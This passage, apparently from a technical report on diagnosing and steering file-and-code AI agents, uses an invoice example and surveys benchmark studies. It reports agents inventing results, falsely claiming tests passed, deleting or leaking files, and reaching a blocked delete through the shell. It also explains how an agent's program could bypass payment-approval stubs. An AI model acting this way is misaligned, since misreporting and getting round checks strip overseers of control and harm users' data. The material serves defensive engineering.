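    invoice = get_invoice(number)
    total += invoice["amount"]
Path("total.txt").write_text(str(total))
print("Total:", total)
```

The trace contains one action and one line of output, `Total: 48200.0`. The program didn't crash, so there is no traceback. Comparing the folder before and after the run shows only that the program wrote the same number to `total.txt`.

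The investigator starts with the program. The program adds every amount and has no branches, which rules out an arithmetic error. It also never reads the `notes` field, so it would treat any unusual invoice like the rest. Next, the investigator opens `batch.txt` and finds the right twenty numbers.

If the agent keeps its programs in git, the investigator can compare this version with the one that produced last month's correct total:

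```diff
     invoice = get_invoice(number)
-    sign = -1 if "credit note" in invoice["notes"] else 1
-    total += sign * invoice["amount"]
+    total += invoice["amount"]
```

The old program subtracted credit notes and the new one doesn't. The investigator now knows what the faulty change was and when it was made, which the structured calls could not have shown. An agent that wrote a new program every month and threw it away would leave no earlier version to compare.

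The investigator still doesn't know which invoice caused the error, because the program never printed the invoices and the trace doesn't contain them. Fetching all twenty again would show that it was A-1052, if nobody has changed or deleted that invoice since.

So the program records the rule but not the data it was applied to, and the structured calls record only the data. Either can make the fault quicker to diagnose, depending on where it is. If the invoice system had returned a wrong amount, the structured trace would contain that amount, but the program would look correct.

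### Logging the calls inside a program

A developer can fill the gap in the data by making every stub log its own calls:

```python
def get_invoice(number: str) -> dict:
    log({"tool": "get_invoice", "number": number})
    result = call_tool("get_invoice", {"number": number})
    log({"tool": "get_invoice", "number": number, "result": result})
    return result
```

If the tool never answers, the first entry still shows that the program sent the request. The model doesn't read the log, so logging adds nothing to its context.

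The agent's own code could overwrite a log kept inside the sandbox. It is safer to log the calls outside the sandbox, in the software that passes requests to the real tools. Each entry should identify the program that made the call, as the requests in Anthropic's hosted version already do.

Entries also need start and finish times if calls can overlap. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *CodeTracer* that Claude Code's parallel tool calls caused ordering problems that didn't arise in research agents that make one call at a time.

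Stubs log only the calls that pass through them, and an agent with a shell can bypass them by using `curl` to send a request straight to the invoice system. To record such requests, the harness has to route the sandbox's network traffic through software that logs it.

### What it takes to replay a run

Running the faulty program again today is not a replay, because its surroundings may have changed. To reproduce the original result, the investigator needs several things from the time of the run:

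- **The input files.** Someone may have edited `batch.txt` since.
- **The tool responses.** The supplier may have withdrawn the credit note, in which case the program would now return a different total.
- **The software versions.** A newer library might read an empty cell as zero where the old one stopped with an error.
- **The date and any random numbers the program used.** A program that selects "invoices due this week" will select different ones next week.

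During a replay, the stub looks up each response in the log instead of contacting the real tool, so even a program that sends payments is safe to replay. The investigator can test the diagnosis by restoring the two deleted lines and running the program on the saved responses. If the total becomes €47,000, the missing rule accounts for the whole error.

Code has an advantage here because the program applies the same rule to the same data every time. A log of structured calls can supply the same saved responses, but the model would have to work out the total again, and this time it might account for the credit note.

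The advantage doesn't extend to the model's decision to write that program. The harness can play back the model's recorded replies, but once the investigator changes something, the model has to generate new ones. These vary between runs, and the provider may have replaced the model since the original run. The investigator therefore needs many runs to tell whether a change made a difference.

*TrajAudit* (2026) puts the average cost of rerunning a coding task at nearly a dollar. At that rate, investigating a single failure by testing a change at each of 40 steps, with ten complete runs per step, would cost almost $400.

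### Locating the first mistake

Several benchmarks measure how well a model can find the faulty step in a failed run. The first results were poor.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from systems in which several agents work together to answer questions. Three experts labelled the decisive mistake in each one, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels.

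GPT-4o then tried to find the same mistakes. The most accurate method showed GPT-4o the log one step at a time and stopped when GPT-4o reported a mistake, but this identified the right step only 14.2% of the time. Every method did worse on longer logs, and accuracy was close to zero on logs with 93 to 130 steps.

An approximate answer can still save time. On the logs of one hand-built system, GPT-4o came within five steps of the mistake 43% of the time when it read the whole log at once. In those cases, a person would have about ten steps to check.

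Deshpande and colleagues set the harder task of finding and classifying every error in a run. Their 148 traces contain 841 errors, and each trace took an annotator 30 to 40 minutes. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and type of 18% of the errors in one set of traces and 5% in another. Three of the eight models couldn't fit traces from the second set into their context windows.

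Later benchmarks suggest that better records help a great deal. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three systems. They placed software between each agent and its model to record everything the model received, as well as what it produced. They then asked another agent to find the decisive step, and removed parts of the record to see what mattered:

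| What the investigating agent had | Correct step |
|---|---|
| Full trace | 30% |
| Full trace without the description of the system | 23% |
| Full trace without the model's inputs | 19% |
| Neither the description nor the inputs | 17% |

In the invoice job, an investigator would need the model's inputs to find out whether it had seen the old rule for credit notes before it wrote the new program. A team that keeps only its agent's programs, files and printed results lacks this evidence, however readable those records are.

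Chen and colleagues also let the investigating agent restart the failed system from a suspected step with a different input to see what would have happened. This raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. The published percentages amount to two more correct answers for each of the three systems, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Their method mainly replayed single steps, and longer replays might help more.

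Li and colleagues changed how the trace is organized. They studied coding agents built on four frameworks, on tasks such as fixing bugs and working in a terminal. Annotators worked backwards from each failed test to the decision that caused it. The resulting benchmark has about 3,300 runs.

The tool CodeTracer first converts logs from different formats into a standard one. It then arranges the agent's steps in a tree. Each action that changes something starts a new branch, while actions that only look at something stay together. If an invoice agent read files 30 times and edited its program twice, the tree would have two changes to examine.

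These are the F1 scores for finding the faulty steps:

| How the model read the run | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Standard format | 30% | 31% | 29% |
| Standard format and tree | 47% | 48% | 46% |

The middle row is recalculated from the published precision and recall, because the paper's F1 scores for that version seem to use a different method from the others. Together, the changes also reduced the tokens GPT-5 processed per run from 58,500 to 31,100, though the tree accounted for only about 6,800 of the tokens saved.

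This is the best evidence that separating changes from everything else helps with diagnosis. Files make that separation easier because a harness can compare the folder before and after each action. But the same separation is possible with a tool-calling agent if each tool is labeled as read-only or as able to change data.

All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably find more of the mistakes. Experts also don't fully agree on the right answers for the benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues had experts label the same runs independently, their agreement on the decisive step was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

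This is difficult partly because "the first mistake" can mean different things. Suppose the invoice agent had a separate step for checking totals, and that step missed the credit note. Who&When would count the faulty program as the decisive mistake, because correcting it would have fixed the result. Chen and colleagues would blame the check, because the run could still have recovered until then.

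*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reproduces a prompt with a third rule, that the investigating model must never count a tool's response as an error. If the invoice system returned a wrong amount, the first mistake under this rule would be whichever later step should have caught it, or there would be no mistake. A team that wants to prevent the next failure may need to fix both the program and the check, regardless of which one a benchmark would count as the mistake.

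### Whether code makes mistakes easier to find

None of these studies compares how quickly or accurately anyone diagnoses failures in file-and-code agents and tool-calling agents on the same tasks. They allow some indirect comparisons, but the results are mixed.

In the study by Deshpande and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5% on traces from an agent that wrote Python to fix software bugs and 18% on traces from agents that researched questions. The gap may not be due to code, because the bug-fixing traces were about twice as long, averaging 617,000 tokens compared with 287,000, and accuracy fell with length throughout the study. The researchers had also given the bug-fixing agent extra restrictions to provoke more mistakes.

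Chen and colleagues found almost no difference between the designs. Given full traces, their investigating agent located the decisive step in 29.6% of the failures of SWE-agent, which edits code, and in 30.6% and 30.8% of the failures of two question-answering systems. The tasks differed here too, so the similar scores don't show that the designs are equally easy to diagnose.

In the same study, for a system that assembles a team of agents for each question, the investigator correctly blamed the data-processing agents in 53% of the failures they had caused, but the web-searching agents in only 22% of theirs. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because a failed script or a badly parsed file leaves a clear trace, while search results are often ambiguous. The result favours code, but it shows an advantage of computation over web search, which might remain if both agents used structured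 calls.

Anyone running a direct comparison would have to decide whether the code agent's stubs log their calls, because that alone could change the result.

Longer programs would also be harder to check. The faulty program above takes a minute to read, but an agent might write 300 lines with a separate branch for each kind of document. The reader would then have to work out which branches ran, and on which invoices, before judging whether any of them was wrong. Twenty logged calls could be quicker to check. None of the studies measures how long people take to read agents' programs, so they don't show when a program is quicker to check than a log of calls.

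The agent can make this easier by having the program print how many items went through each branch. For the invoice total, an accountant expecting a credit note would have been suspicious as soon as they saw a line such as `20 added, 0 subtracted`.

### A debugger tested on people

When the harness causes a failure, the agent's program can look correct. If the stub had returned each invoice without its `notes` field, even a program with the right rule could not have recognized the credit note.

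The faulty code can be hard to find. Wang, Shi and colleagues explain in *Harness Handbook* (2026) that one behaviour of a large harness may depend on code in several files and at several stages of a run. Someone who knows that the agent ignores notes may therefore have to search the whole harness to find where they disappeared.

Hutter and Pradel tested whether a better debugger helps people with such bugs. Their tool, AgentStepper, shows a run as two conversations side by side, one between the harness and the model and the other between the harness and its tools. A language model summarizes each message in one sentence, and the user can open the full text.

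The debugger also saves the project in a git history after every tool call, separately from any history the agent keeps. The user can click on an action and see which lines it changed, even if the agent later undid the change. During a live run, the user can pause before any step and edit a prompt, a tool call or a tool's response. Connecting the debugger to three existing agents required changing only 39 to 42 lines of code in each.

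Twelve people took part in the study. One group used AgentStepper, and the other read raw logs with any tool they liked. Everyone answered 14 questions about a run in which an agent got stuck repeating the same edit, then looked for a bug in each of two harnesses:

| | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Score on questions about the run | 64% | 67% |
| Bugs identified | 17% | 60% |
| Frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

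The difference in bugs identified is large, but it comes from at most 24 attempts. The scores for understanding the run were nearly the same.

The study compares two ways of reading a run and does not test whether one kind of agent is easier to debug. It also does not separate the effect of the saved file versions from that of the summaries, the layout or the ability to pause. But its results suggest that the debugging tool can matter a great deal, so a comparison of agent designs would have to give both groups equally good tools.

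### Why the model chose as it did

In the invoice example, the investigator can use git to find out when the rule for credit notes disappeared, but not why the model left it out. The model may never have opened the old program, or it may have assumed that the batch contained no credit notes.

The agent might have left an explanation, such as this comment in the program:

```python
# Credit notes are handled elsewhere, so add every amount.
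```

The comment is useful evidence because it shows the investigator what to check. But the model wrote it in the same output as the code, and it may not state the real cause of the choice. The model may not have taken credit notes into account until it wrote the comment. If the investigator asks the agent afterwards, the agent will generate a new explanation from the same records, and that may not state the real cause either.

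An agent's stated plan can contradict the action that follows it. In an example from Deshpande and colleagues, an agent wrote that it would pass a detailed task to a search agent, but its code only printed the task on the screen. Someone who read only the plan would wrongly think the search agent had received the task, which is a good reason to read both the plan and the code.

Files can mislead in a similar way. Li and colleagues report that when none of their models could solve a task, the agents often invented evidence or presented placeholder output as real results. A results file made this way would look complete, and a reader could find out that the agent had never fetched the data only by checking the program or the log of tool calls.

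In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for agents that add features to software, researchers check the trace when an agent dismisses a failed test as unrelated to its work. They label the agent's claim as supported, unverified or contradicted. The claim is supported only if the agent ran the test on the original code and saw it fail there too. An investigator could likewise check the comment about credit notes by searching for any other program that subtracts them.

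This kind of investigation may be harder with newer models. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Investigators can still learn which information influenced a choice. They first check the model's input when it wrote the program. If the old program and the accountant's notes were missing from that input, the model had no access to the rule. They can then repeat the step many times, with and without the notes. Suppose the new program subtracts credit notes in 18 of 20 runs with the notes and in 3 of 20 without them. The missing notes would then account for most of the failures, and the team would know what to correct without knowing how the model reasoned.

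## Changing what an agent does through its files and code

Once a team knows that its agent left out the rule for credit notes, it can add the rule to the plan, a note, an instruction file, the saved program or the tool stubs. The choice determines when the change takes effect and whether software enforces the rule or the model only reads it.

### Five places to make a change

| What a person edits | When the change takes effect | What applies it |
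|---|---|---|
| The plan, such as `plan.md` | When the agent next opens the file | The model |
| A saved note | When a later step or job retrieves it | The model |
| An instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` | Usually at the start of the next session | The model |
| A saved program, such as `check.py` | The next time the program starts | The interpreter |
| A rule in a tool stub | The next time a program loads the stub | The interpreter, for calls that use the stub |

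For the first three, a harness can only show the model the text. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that an instruction file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it, so a missed rule may go unnoticed unless other software checks. The interpreter applies the last two whenever the agent runs the saved program or calls the stub. But if the agent writes a new program instead of running `check.py`, it loses any correction someone made in that file.

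Deleting a wrong note may not be enough either. If the agent also keeps the conversation the note came from, it may find the same claim there and write the note again. Correcting the note and dating the correction is safer.

A tool-calling agent can also have a plan, notes, an instruction file and rules in its tools. Only the saved program is specific to agents that write code, so tests of instruction files are weak evidence about which design is easier to steer.

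### A currency rule changed halfway

Suppose the agent has checked 200 of the 400 invoices and is running `check.py` on the third batch. The ledger is in euros, so the program reports every dollar invoice as a mismatch. The accountant adds a rule to `plan.md` to convert dollar amounts to euros at the exchange rate on the invoice date before comparing them.

The old rule survives in several places:

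- The running program keeps using it, because Python read `check.py` when the program started. Editing `check.py` now would not change the current batch.
- `check.py` still contains the old comparison, so the fourth batch will use it too unless someone changes the program.
- The model's context still contains the old plan until the agent opens the file again.
- In a persistent interpreter, a comparison function that the agent imported earlier stays in memory even after someone edits its file.
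- `results.jsonl` still lists the dollar invoices from the first two batches as mismatches.

The accountant therefore has to stop the program, make sure that `check.py` has the new rule, and have the agent recheck the affected invoices. This is much easier if the program records the invoice's currency and the version of the rules with each result:

```json
{"invoice": "A-1047", "currency": "USD", "match": false, "rules": 1}
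```

A short program can then find the results that the new rule might change:

```python
import json
from pathlib import Path

lines = Path("results.jsonl").read_text().splitlines()
results = [json.loads(line) for line in lines]
redo = [r["invoice"] for r in results
        if r["rules"] < 2 and r["currency"] == "USD"]
print(len(redo), "to check again:", redo)
```

The euro invoices don't need another check, because both versions treat them the same way. When the agent adds the new results to the file, anything that reads it must use the latest line for each invoice.

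Telling the agent in words to redo its work may be less dependable. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether agents obey open-source projects' rules about AI contributions. Agents followed instructions that extended their work, but not ones that required them to undo it, and stronger models were no better at following instructions to undo work. Rechecking invoices is a milder request than abandoning a contribution. Still, the accountant should rerun the program above afterwards, counting only each invoice's latest result, to see whether anything remains.

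### Whether agents follow instruction files

Most of the evidence on steering comes from coding projects, where instruction files are common. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that the median project gives its agents 818 words of instructions, and that 98.2% of projects with such files include at least one rule.

A rule has no effect if the harness never loads the file. *Memorix* tested nine rules in several harnesses, with four runs for each rule. With the rules in `CLAUDE.md`, Claude Code followed eight of the nine in every run. No harness followed the ninth, which tested whether a written statement of priority would settle a conflict. With the same rules in `AGENTS.md`, which the tested version of Claude Code did not load, it still complied in 14 of 36 runs, probably because the model would have done some of what the rules required anyway. Claude Code has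 supported `AGENTS.md` since September 2026, but the same problem can still occur with other harnesses and file names.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents follow instruction files in real projects. They collected instruction files from 268 projects, along with 6,541 sets of changes that agents had made while those files were in force. A model then wrote a script to check each instruction that would leave visible evidence in the changed files. They could test 2,053 instructions against at least one set of changes.

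Agents complied with an instruction 59.8% of the time on average, but the median was 100%. They therefore followed at least half of the instructions every time and the others no more than about 20% of the time on average. A team may gain more from finding the few rules its agent always ignores than from rewriting the whole file.

These rates are rough. When Voria and colleagues examined 94 of the scripts, only 67 checked the right thing. Some were too strict, such as by requiring a file name that the instruction gave only as an example. Others could count irrelevant changes as compliant. The study had no comparison without instruction files, so some of the compliance may be what agents do by default. It also could not test rules such as "run the linter", because running a linter, which checks code for common faults, may not change any files.

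Controlled experiments confirm that instruction files change agents' behaviour. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents used the Python package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

### Whether the files improve the work

Following the instructions in these files did not make the agents more successful. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of model and harness on 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 from less popular projects whose developers had written instruction files. Model-generated files lowered success by an average of 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while raising cost by 20% and 23%. Files written by developers raised success by 2.4%. None of these changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly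 better than the generated ones.

The developers' files also made agents more expensive to run. Gloaguen and colleagues report a maximum increase of 19%, but their published costs show an average increase of 19% and an increase of 42% for GPT-5.2. With the files, agents ran more tests and read more of the project. Many files describe the project's layout, but these descriptions did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

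*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no clear effect on success either. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 53.3% of its attempts without an instruction file and 55.6% with one. Codex, running GPT-5.5, passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The study had at most 17 tasks per agent, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Khatri also examined attempts that nearly succeeded and found that they failed because of faulty design or code, which no fact in the file would have fixed.

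One project's file included a warning that seemed useful: its full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the average attempt took 23% less time. This result came from only five tasks, and Codex showed no similar saving. An earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, which Voria and colleagues summarize, found that instruction files were associated with a 28.6% shorter running time and 16.6% fewer tokens. The effect on running time and token use may therefore depend on the file's contents and on the agent.

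Following a rule can also make an agent fail. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a 278-word file with rules for writing safe code. One rule was to add idempotency keys, like those that prevent repeat payments. Another was to do exactly what the task specified. These tasks didn't specify such keys, so the two rules conflicted.

Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. With a neutral file of the same length it scored 100%, so the rules caused the drop, not the extra text. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although its work failed most of the hidden tests. Its own tests had passed because they included the requirement it had added. Dhuri ran each combination once, and the 11 steps came from only four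 small projects, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The result is still a reason to check any new general rule against tasks that the agent already does well.

### Whether skill folders help

A skill is a folder of reusable instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with scripts. The harness usually shows the model only the skill's name and description, and the model opens the rest if it seems useful. The accountant could put the rules for foreign currencies in a skill and leave them out of the prompt for other jobs.

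Skills have improved success much more than general instruction files have. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks in areas such as finance, science and cybersecurity. Expert-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The average gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models already know more of the procedures.

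Still, agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy method, or a worse one than the model would have chosen itself. A skill's effect also depends on the agent using it. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same skills with nine combinations of model and harness. On 37% of tasks, the skills helped some combinations and hurt others.

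Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, argue that SkillsBench makes skills look too useful because its skills fit their tasks so closely. In one example about floods, the skills supplied the exact data source and code for the calculation. Li and colleagues say that they rejected skills containing answers to a specific task, but a skill can omit the answer and still contain most of the method. Liu and colleagues made the skills progressively harder to find and then removed the closely matched ones. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

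| Skills available | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Matched skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| Matched skills, with the agent choosing which to load | 51.2% |
| Matched skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| Search of 34,000 skills, including the matched ones | 40.1% |
| Search of 34,000 skills, without the matched ones | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Two other models did slightly worse with the unmatched skills than with none. A company that writes a skill for a monthly job is closer to the conditions at the top of the table, and one that downloads skills from a public collection is closer to those at the bottom. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found at least one defect in 91.8% of 138,133 public skill files, and skills with faulty names or descriptions were harder for software to find.

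In SkillsBench, the most exhaustive skills raised success by 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact ones. However, these skills belonged to different tasks, so the result doesn't show that shortening a given skill would help. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) tested that directly on 40 tasks. A small model solved 26.7% without a skill, 42.5% with the original skill and 44.2% after a program had shortened it. When a model rewrote the skill in a structured form, success fell to 29.2%, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap. Shortening the skills did not reduce the cost of running the agent.

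Agents can also write skills for themselves, with mixed results. In SkillsBench, agents that wrote skills before attempting a task scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents without skills. Some never opened the skills they had written, and others followed instructions in them that were confidently stated but wrong. Bechard and colleagues instead let their terminal agent save notes as it worked through many tasks on the same platform. Its success rate rose by 1.6 points on GitLab, 3.4 on ServiceNow and 5.3 on ERPNext. The average cost per task fell from $0.78 to $0.44 on ServiceNow but rose from $0.28 to $0.31 on GitLab, whose API the model could already use well.

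The timing may explain the difference. Bechard and colleagues' agent mostly saved pitfalls and field names, which it had learned from its own errors. An agent that writes a skill before trying the task can draw only on what it already knows. Bechard and colleagues ran the tasks once, in one order and with one model, so the benefit could be larger or smaller in a different order.

### Approving a call and approving a script

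Suppose the accountant lets the agent pay matched invoices but wants to approve the payments. With structured calls, the harness can hold each request and show the invoice number, amount and currency. The accountant knows what each request will do, but has to review 20 payments one at a time, and no single request shows the rule the agent is following.

A code agent might ask for approval of this instead:

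```python
for r in results:
    if r["match"]:
        pay_invoice(r["invoice"], r["amount"], r["currency"])
```

The accountant can see the rule and needs to make only one decision. But the program doesn't show which invoices it will pay, because that depends on the data in `results`. If an earlier bug marked a disputed invoice as a match, the script would look the same. The agent could first save the list of payments and print it for approval, but the program must then pay from that list rather than read `results` again, since the data may have changed after the accountant approved it.

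A check inside the stub restores control over each call:

```python
def pay_invoice(number: str, amount: float, currency: str) -> dict:
    """Pay one supplier invoice."""
    request = {"number": number, "amount": amount, "currency": currency}
    if currency != "EUR" or amount > 1000:
        ask_person("pay_invoice", request)  # raises an error if refused
    return call_tool("pay_invoice", request)
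```

The program now pauses only for large or foreign payments, and the accountant sees the actual amount each time. If the accountant refuses, the program receives an error it can handle, for example, by skipping that invoice.

People can also take longer to approve a call than the software allows. If the call times out and the agent retries, the accountant may see the same payment request twice and approve both. The application should use the request's key to detect the repeat and show it only once.

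An agent can easily bypass the check in this stub, even by accident. Its program could call `call_tool("pay_invoice", ...)` directly, or change the stub if the stub's file is in a writable folder. Developers can prevent both kinds of bypass by moving the check outside the sandbox, as with the log of calls.

Even there, a program can bypass the check with `curl` if the sandbox has network access and the bank's login details. A program with disk access could also mark a disputed invoice as a match in `results.jsonl`, and the later request to pay €480 would look ordinary. A limit on single payments doesn't stop a program from splitting €1,800 into two payments of €900 unless the check also keeps a running total.

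A network filter can catch requests that bypass the stubs. In Dhuri's experiment, agents behind such a filter tried to make forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the filter blocked all of them. In runs with a neutral instruction file and no filter, similar requests reached the service in 7 of 45. Because of a mistake in the script, no agent was tested with the rules file but without the filter, so the experiment can't show how much the written rules alone would have prevented.

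Teams can also turn written rules into checks. *ContextCov* (2026) describes software that uses a model to convert an instruction file into small programs that check the agent's actions and code as it works. When someone edits the file, the software regenerates only the affected checks. This makes enforced rules almost as easy to change as written ones, but a faulty check would enforce the wrong rule. The model-generated scripts of Voria and colleagues contained errors, which suggests that teams should test each check on examples before relying on it.

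Rules in the harness's own code can be harder to change, because several parts of the code may implement one rule. Wang and colleagues' *Harness Handbook* maps behaviours to code. They found that such a map helped a model plan more complete changes with fewer tokens, most of all when the relevant code was widely scattered.

### Whether developers should write the loop

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, propose moving more of the agent's behaviour into enforced code. They argue that a developer's program should decide which steps run, in what order and when to stop. It should call the model only for work that needs judgement or writing. In the invoice job, the program might look like this:

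```python
for number in numbers:
    invoice, entry = get_invoice(number), find_entry(number)
    match = same_amount(invoice, entry)
    if invoice["notes"]:
        match = ask_model("Do these agree?", invoice, entry)
    save_result(number, match)
```

The program checks every invoice once, whatever the model replies. Each model call can be short because it needs only one invoice and its ledger entry. In the full design, a call's context contains the chain of functions that led to it and summaries of finished calls, so its length depends on how deeply the calls are nested rather than how many steps the agent has taken.

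Their main argument is that a model may make a mistake at each step, and these errors accumulate over a long job. Their example is a model that has to summarize eight web pages and fetches one twice, misses another or stops early. A better model makes fewer such mistakes, but only a loop in code guarantees eight repetitions.

This objection is strong against making the model choose every step, but weaker against code actions. An agent that writes programs can write the same loop, and the interpreter will run it just as exactly. Qi and colleagues agree that code is the right form for an agent's actions, but they still object to letting the model decide which program to write, what to do after it runs and when the job is finished.

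Saved state can reduce those risks without a fixed loop written by the developer. Yu and colleagues' agent chose its own steps but saw its files before each one. It finished its list of papers in every run with two strong models, but its coverage varied widely with a small model. A fixed loop would prevent that kind of inconsistency.

Qi and colleagues tested their design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer screen. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, their agent succeeded on 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps, while the same model scored 72.1% in the public ranking with up to 100 steps. These scores cover only three of the benchmark's domains, and the two systems probably differed in more than who controlled the loop, so the 15-point gap doesn't measure the effect of that difference.

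*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it changed only the control of the workflow and kept the models, prompts and tools the same. It studied the translation of programs from COBOL, an old business language, to Python. In the group of programs with the largest difference, each successful translation cost about $40 with a fixed workflow and more than $140 when the model was in control. Correctness did not improve in proportion to the extra spending. This is good evidence that a fixed workflow can save money on a job with known stages, but the study didn't test a model that writes its own loop.

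Letting the model write the control flow makes the most sense when nobody knows the steps in advance. Bechard and colleagues' terminal agent ordered the iPad by trying addresses until one worked. If a developer had written the control flow, they would have had to anticipate that search or call a model that could carry it out. Qi and colleagues accept that open-ended research may suit an agent that directs itself. Their own design lets the model choose between branches and propose new functions, which the program accepts only if they pass its tests.

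A model can also write the workflow once as ordinary software that runs repeatedly. *Compiled AI* (2026) describes a system that uses 9,600 tokens to generate and check a program, which then runs without a model. Calling a model each time would use 552 tokens per transaction, so the program uses fewer tokens overall after about 17 transactions.

For the monthly invoice check, the agent could write `check.py`, a developer could review and test it, and the harness could run that version every month. The accountant's currency rule would then apply to every invoice in the next run. But the accountant might need a developer to change the script, whereas anyone can add a sentence to `plan.md`.

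## Damage from file and code access, and how it is limited

One mistake by an agent with a shell can affect every file and system its login gives it access to, whereas a fixed workflow confines an agent to the steps a developer wrote.

Suppose the accountant asks the agent to clear out temporary files after the monthly check. An agent whose only tools are `get_invoice` and `find_entry` can't do this, but it also can't delete the ledger, so the worst it can do is give a wrong report. A file-and-code agent can do the job with one delete command, but a wrong path in that command could delete the results, the ledger or the accountant's whole home folder.

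A program can also repeat a mistake before anyone sees the first result. This one is meant to convert the dollar amounts in a ledger file to euros:

```python
for entry in ledger:
    entry["amount"] *= rate
save(ledger)
```

The code never checks the currency, so it changes the euro amounts too, and running it again would convert every amount a second time. An agent that updated one entry at a time could make the same mistake, but someone might stop it after a few entries.

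Even a precaution can increase the damage. For example, a stub that logs every tool result for debugging will also log any password or bank details that a tool returns, and any program that can open the log can read them.

Code can also protect private data. Anthropic describes a harness that replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before they reach the model. The real values still pass from one tool to the next.

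Restricted tools reduce the possible harm but don't remove it. An agent with `pay_invoice` can still pay the wrong supplier. The restriction also means agents complete fewer tasks, as the low success rates of Bechard and colleagues' tool-list agents showed.

### What 290 public reports show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), presented at the operating-systems conference SOSP, has the largest collection of such accidents. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking permission.

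Researchers gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents misused their access to files. Of these, 205 were issues on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

The 290 reports include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack, and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. The researchers developed their categories by classifying 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels.

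Agents overwrote files in 44% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, deleted files in 39%, and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved a permanent loss, 29% took substantial work to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.

In 68% of the accidents where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, for example by reporting invented test results. Most users noticed the harm at once, but about one in six noticed it late or not at all.

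The causes overlap, so these counts add up to more than 290:

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model did something other than what the user wanted | 130 | Asked to delete only the files it had created, an agent deleted all the project's code |
| The model didn't follow an instruction | 56 | The instruction had dropped out of the context in a long session |
| The model followed hostile text in something it read | 21 | An agent leaked secrets after reading a web page |
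| A technical safeguard failed | 147 | A rule blocked the agent's delete tool, so it deleted the file through the shell |
| Fixed rules were too loose or too strict | 130 | A user turned off delete protection for one cleanup, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project |
| The user had approved actions in advance | 80 | The user had switched off all permission requests |
| The permission request was uninformative | 31 | The request named a setup script but didn't show what the script would do |

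Much of this damage comes from shell commands. In 77 reports, a harness applied rules to its built-in file tools but not to shell commands. Some harnesses also check each command against a list of forbidden ones, but this fails because many different commands can delete a file. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` but deleted the user's home directory instead, because that is what `~` means in the shell. A tool that accepted only exact file names inside the project would have prevented this.

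Zhong and colleagues conclude that users and agents have too little information about what a command does to files and too little control over it. The evidence is good because the same problems recur in products from several companies.

The reports can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without an accident, and people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Copilot in 28, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. The 21 reports of hostile text don't show that attacks are rarer than mistakes, since a victim may never notice a leak.

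### Making file changes visible and reversible

Zhong and colleagues propose that the file system itself should show which files each command read or changed, undo changes, and block sensitive access before it happens. Every file access goes through the file system, so an agent can't get around a rule by choosing another command.

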